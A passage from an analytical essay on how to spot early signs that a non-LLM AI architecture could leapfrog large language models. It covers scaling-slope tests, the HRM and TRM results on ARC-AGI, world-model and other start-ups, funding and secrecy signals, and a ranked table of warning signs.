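Over one tenfold step, the real difference of 0.026 is only 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be chance, but over three steps it is about 4.5 standard errors. A clear change of slope would be strong evidence because such changes are rare. The pseudonymous writer Gwern points out in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) that even transformers and convolutional networks have similar exponents, despite their very different designs.

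A challenger's progress has to be measured against current LLMs. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency of mixture-of-experts transformers grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not relative to ordinary transformers, because they assume a constant gain over those. A start-up that compared itself with an old method could show investors an exponential curve without gaining on today's LLMs.

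Researchers can then estimate where the two curves cross, and whether any existing cluster could train a model that large. In the earlier invented example, they crossed at 10²⁴ FLOP, which costs about $4 million. If the estimated difference between the exponents were off by 25%, the crossover could be as low as 7 × 10²² FLOP, costing $300,000, or as high as 10²⁶ FLOP, costing more than $400 million. The main use of such a rough forecast is to justify paying for another test, ten times larger, that narrows the range.

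The distance to the crossover also limits how much warning people get. If the crossover is at 1,000 times the scale of the largest test so far, a group whose budget grows 4.1-fold a year will take about five years to reach it, but a large company could reach it with its next training run.

It would be a good sign if a challenger needed much less data than an LLM on unrelated tasks, such as learning a language, controlling a robot and forecasting the weather. A method that saves data in only one field may just have built-in assumptions that suit that field. To test this, researchers could train the challenger and an LLM from scratch on the same small dataset in each field and count how many examples each needs to reach a fixed score. They should also include a pretrained LLM, since a challenger that beats only LLMs trained from scratch may have no practical advantage.

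Another sign would be learning that continues after training. LLMs can use new information within a conversation, but their weights stay fixed. Developers can update the weights, but this often damages older skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A fair test would give the challenger several weeks of unfamiliar work and regularly check both its new and old skills. It should also let the competing LLM keep written notes, because merely matching an LLM that has notes would not be much of an advance.

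A challenger's success on a task where LLMs have stopped improving is a weaker sign than it may seem, because a stall can end quickly. LLMs went from very low scores on ARC-AGI-3 to nearly perfect ones in about two months. The sign would be stronger if LLM scores had stayed flat for several generations, despite more compute and training aimed at the task, and if nobody had trained the challenger specifically for that task.

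All these results need independent replication with equal compute and equal effort on tuning, though the latter is hard to arrange. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up transformers with a simple training method called SGD, except with small batches. But another team found settings that brought SGD's performance close to that of Adam, the usual method. A challenger can therefore look bad because nobody has learned how to train it, or look good because its inventors barely tuned the LLM they compared it with.

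### A false alarm, or half of one

In June 2025 Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient, a Singapore-based AI lab, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). It had 27 million parameters, almost 200,000 times fewer than Patel's estimate for the leading LLMs. Its brain-inspired design had a slow module for planning and a fast one for details. The paper reported a score of 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Posts about the paper got more than 4 million views.

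The model seemed to show several signs at once. It was tiny, had learned from only about 1,000 puzzles, and did well on a test designed to be hard for deep learning. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that when the organisation ran the model on hidden puzzles, it scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize called the first score impressive for such a small model but did not consider the second meaningful progress.

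ARC Prize then changed one part of the system at a time to find the source of the gain:

- **The brain-inspired design.** An ordinary transformer of the same size came within about 5 points of HRM, although nobody had tuned it and HRM used more compute.
- **Repeated refinement.** HRM feeds its draft answer back into itself and tries to improve it. Allowing one round of refinement raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it.
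- **Training puzzles.** HRM had trained on the worked examples from the 400 test puzzles, plus 560 other puzzles. Without the other 560, it still scored 31%.
- **Altered copies.** HRM also trained on rotated, flipped and recoloured versions of each puzzle. These helped a lot, but 300 copies per puzzle worked almost as well as the 1,000 in the paper.

HRM's score was legitimate, since the answers it had to give were not in its training data. But most of the score came from learning the rules of those particular puzzles during training, which is much narrower than a general ability to learn quickly. HRM used an identification number to tell which puzzle it was solving and did not use the worked examples when it answered, so it could not attempt a puzzle that was missing from its training data.

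Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau then simplified the design. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) replaced HRM's two modules with a single network of 7 million parameters. It was smaller than HRM, which was modelled on the brain, but performed better. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, and won the competition's first prize for papers.

The fairest comparison came more than a year after HRM, in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*. Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) retrained the main designs with the same data and scoring, and added a model of their own. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved, with two attempts allowed on the ARC-AGI puzzles.

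| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer without refinement | 33.5 | 1.7 | 18.3 |
| HRM, 27 million parameters | 40.3 | 4.2 | 50.0 |
| TRM, 7 million | 44.6 | 2.5 | 87.4 |
| Universal Reasoning Model, 7 million | 53.3 | 7.5 | 77.6 |
| Shakhvalieva and colleagues' model, 13.6 million | 59.5 | 11.7 | 98.4 |

Repeated refinement clearly helps with Sudoku, so the excitement had some basis. Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger LLM, solved none of the puzzles, but unlike the small models, it had no special training for them.

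Tuning mattered as much as design. Shakhvalieva and colleagues trained their model on arithmetic puzzles and changed only which rounds of refinement the training signal passed through. With one setting, the model solved 99.6% of familiar problems but 18% of unfamiliar ones. With another, it solved 96% and 71%. Someone who tested only familiar problems would have chosen the first setting, even though it generalized far worse.

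The small models did not overtake LLMs. *ARC-AGI and Small Models* puts the leading LLMs at 70–80% on ARC-AGI-2, far above anything in the table. Meanwhile, *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) mentions a project that builds the useful part of HRM, its repeated processing, into compact language models. ARC Prize had spent only $148.50 to train HRM and test it on 100 hidden puzzles, so almost anyone could have afforded to compare it with an ordinary transformer from the first week.

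### Who is challenging LLMs now?

World models have attracted the most famous researchers, but they don't all use the term in the same way. LeCun defines a world model as something that lets an AI agent predict the consequences of its own actions (O'Brien, 2026, *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI*). Fei-Fei Li, the founder of World Labs, distinguishes "renderers", which make realistic-looking scenes, "simulators", which reproduce a world's physical structure, and "planners", which work out what an agent should do. A planner could compete with LLMs as a general-purpose agent, but a better renderer would be little evidence that LLMs are about to lose their lead.

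LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, raised $1.03 billion before it was three months old, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). In a statement reposted as Conffab's *AMI Labs* (2026), the company argues that predicting every detail works well for text but badly for data from cameras and other sensors, much of which is unpredictable. It wants its models to learn a more abstract description that leaves out the unpredictable details.

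There is little evidence yet that world models will beat LLMs. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that new papers from LeCun's circle supported the aim of the method but found current models brittle. In 蒋's *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says it is unclear what a world model should represent, or whether an internal model of physical reality would produce general intelligence. The Wikipedia article *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs* says AMI may not have a product to sell for about five years.

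Core Automation is a more direct challenge to LLMs. Its founders are Jerry Tworek, who worked on reinforcement learning at OpenAI, and Rohan Anil, who helped lead the initial training of Google's Gemini models. In an interview summarised in 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), Tworek says LLMs mainly lack the ability to keep learning after release. He wants to build the learning process into the network's design. Anil adds that transformers do too few sequential computation steps before producing each word, and he sees step-by-step reasoning as a workaround that uses a lot of computation. HRM's repeated refinement addresses the same weakness.

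The company has not yet backed these arguments with public results, and it had no commercial product as of May 2026, according to the investment research firm Sacra. Its founders don't insist on abandoning the transformer, so if they succeed, people may disagree about whether they have created a new paradigm.

Two other start-ups have related aims. The Decoder reports that Flapping Airplanes has raised $180 million to build AI that needs far less data, and that it may replace gradient descent, the basic procedure for training neural networks. The company estimates that people are 100,000 to a million times more data-efficient than current models, which describes the problem rather than a result. Adaption Labs, co-founded by Sara Hooker, wants to build models that adapt efficiently to each task. Hooker told Fortune (2026) that most labs won't quadruple the size of their models each year, mainly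 because the current architecture is becoming saturated.

Accelerated Understanding uses neural operators, networks that learn how a whole physical field changes, such as the temperature across a chip. The company says its model can take in 5 trillion units of data at once, about 5 million times as much as leading LLMs, according to a summary of a Reuters report in 凤凰网科技's *拒绝贝索斯重金邀约后，他们做出一款绕开Transformer的新AI* (2026). However, a unit of physical data is not comparable to a word. Earlier research by its co-founder Anima Anandkumar matched the accuracy of conventional weather forecasts. This is good evidence for the method in physics but little evidence that it would work for programming or research, and the company is not mainly trying to produce text.

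The most concrete new result comes from a brain-inspired model. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-million-parameter model from the company Pathway that scored 29.5% on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at $0.0007 per puzzle. A cheap version of GPT-5.6 scored 34.2% and cost about 11 times as much after a price cut. The researchers see their result as the start of a "post-transformer" era, according to Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning*.

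BDH-CQ avoids HRM's main weakness because it learns each rule from the worked examples without having trained on that puzzle. Reviewers from Bielik AI and New York University reproduced the score, but they are also co-authors of the paper and did not have access to the model's weights. The cost comparison uses Pathway's hardware costs but the price OpenAI charges customers. BDH-CQ trained on ARC-style puzzles, whereas GPT-5.6 is a general-purpose system. BDH-CQ could sort up to five objects almost perfectly, but with eight it got only 1 answer in 24 right. So far it looks like an efficient puzzle solver, and there is no published evidence that it has a steeper scaling slope.

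### Departures, money and silence

Social signs, such as senior researchers leaving large companies, can appear before any measurement, but they are harder to interpret because people leave for many reasons. The Decoder reported that Tworek left OpenAI in January 2026, saying that this kind of fundamental research was no longer possible there. His change of mind is interesting because he had been one of the strongest believers in reinforcement learning. But in 2024 he thought AGI might arrive in 2025, so he could be wrong again about what comes next.

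A stronger sign would be experienced people from several companies joining the same small group after seeing its private results. Axios (2026) reports that Core Automation has hired from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Those hires fit this pattern, but a persuasive founder and money to spend could also explain them. If a large company moved its own staff to a new method, there would be no departures to observe.

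Money matters because it pays for large tests. At $6 an hour for an H100 running at 40% of full speed, AMI's $1.03 billion would buy about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, half of Grok 4's training compute. The $500 million that Core Automation is seeking would buy about a quarter of Grok 4's training compute, and Flapping Airplanes' $180 million would buy about twice GPT-4's. All three could test a method at a scale no university can afford, though none could match the largest LLM training runs.

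If a challenger spends most of its money on one training run, that is a better sign than raising the money, because the founders would be risking the company on results they have seen. Raising money shows only that investors believe the founders. Outsiders might notice the spending through a large order for chips, or a research group suddenly renting thousands of them.

When researchers stop publishing, that can also be a warning. A TechCrunch article, summarised in ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), gives AMI Labs as an example of secrecy in the field. Pathway published BDH-CQ's scores but kept its exact update rules and full training recipe private. But LLM developers are secretive too, and a company with no good results also has reasons to stay quiet. It is more informative when a group that has published its scaling curves for years stops just as they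 begin to look good.

### Why there might be no warning

A method whose advantage grows with compute can look unremarkable until somebody pays for large tests, so the best measurement may come too late to serve as an early sign. Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on compute would make such methods harder to discover as well as harder to use.

Researchers also need a common metric to compare slopes. They can compare two language models by how well each predicts the same text, but an AI that learns by acting, or that predicts an abstract description of a video, shares no such score with an LLM. Researchers would have to compare the two by how many tasks each completes, and a young method might score zero at every size they could afford to train.

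Gwern describes a training method that would defeat most of the tests above. It builds on a phenomenon called grokking, in which a small network memorises its practice problems and fails on new ones, then suddenly starts to solve new ones after much more training. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* suggests that LLMs settle too early for solutions that rely on memorising. The proposal has three main parts:

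1. Build an enormous network, perhaps with 100 trillion parameters.
2. Train it on only about 100 million words of very varied text.
3. Repeatedly raise and lower the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The large steps should throw the network out of solutions based on memorising, until it reaches one that works in general.

The network would perform poorly until near the end of training. A company that cancels unpromising runs early would cancel this one, and the researchers might blame a bug or bad settings. Even a successful network might do worse than an LLM on standard tests, which contain many common questions that reward memorising. Gwern rates the idea as "unlikely", and nobody has tried it at this size. Training the network on one pass through the text would take only about 6 × 10²² FLOP, but holding it in memory would take roughly 20,000 H100s,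 so few groups could run the experiment.

Gwern proposes a test that requires fewer resources. Researchers would measure error on only the hardest 0.1% of arithmetic problems and check whether the new method's error falls more steeply than the old method's as training increases. The new method could pass even if its error on these problems started much higher and its average error on all problems was worse at every size.

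The scenario Byrnes forecasts is harder to guard against. He expects the decisive algorithm to look like a niche subfield shortly before it succeeds. Its inventors might not be famous or work at any of the companies above, and they might not need large investments. At the fast end of his forecast, there might be a week's warning. Small experiments could still reveal a steeper slope, but only if somebody thought the subfield was worth measuring.

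### Which signs deserve the most attention?

The ranking below puts the most useful signs first. It is a judgement, and the warning times are rough guesses for cases where a leapfrog is coming and outsiders can see the sign. A sign counts as a false alarm if it appears and no leapfrog follows within five years.

| Rank | Sign | Likely warning | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent teams confirm a steeper slope over at least three tenfold steps in compute | 6 months to 2 years | Fairly rare |
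| 2 | The system keeps learning for weeks without forgetting | 1 to 2 years | Sometimes |
| 3 | It needs far less data on several unrelated tasks | 1 to 3 years | Sometimes |
| 4 | The predicted crossover is within reach of existing clusters | 3 months to 1 year | Sometimes |
| 5 | A developer spends most of its money on one large test | 3 months to 1 year | Often |
| 6 | Only the inventors have measured a steeper slope | 1 to 3 years | Often |
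| 7 | It succeeds on a task where LLMs have stalled | 0 to 6 months | Often |
| 8 | A group that used to publish its results stops | 0 to 2 years | Usually |
| 9 | Senior researchers leave to start a rival | 2 to 5 years | Nearly always |

The earliest signs tend to be the least reliable. The present challengers clearly show only the last one.

Even a good sign will often mislead, because leapfrogs are rare. Suppose one of 20 known challengers will leapfrog LLMs, and a test flags 80% of real cases but also 10% of the others. On average it will flag 0.8 real cases and 1.9 false ones, so a flagged challenger has only about a 30% chance of being the real one. If a second test of the same quality also flags it, the chance rises to about 77%, provided the two tests go wrong for different reasons. A steeper slope and a predicted crossover come from the same curves, so seeing both adds little to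 seeing one. A steeper slope confirmed by outsiders, in a system that also keeps learning after release, would be much stronger evidence.
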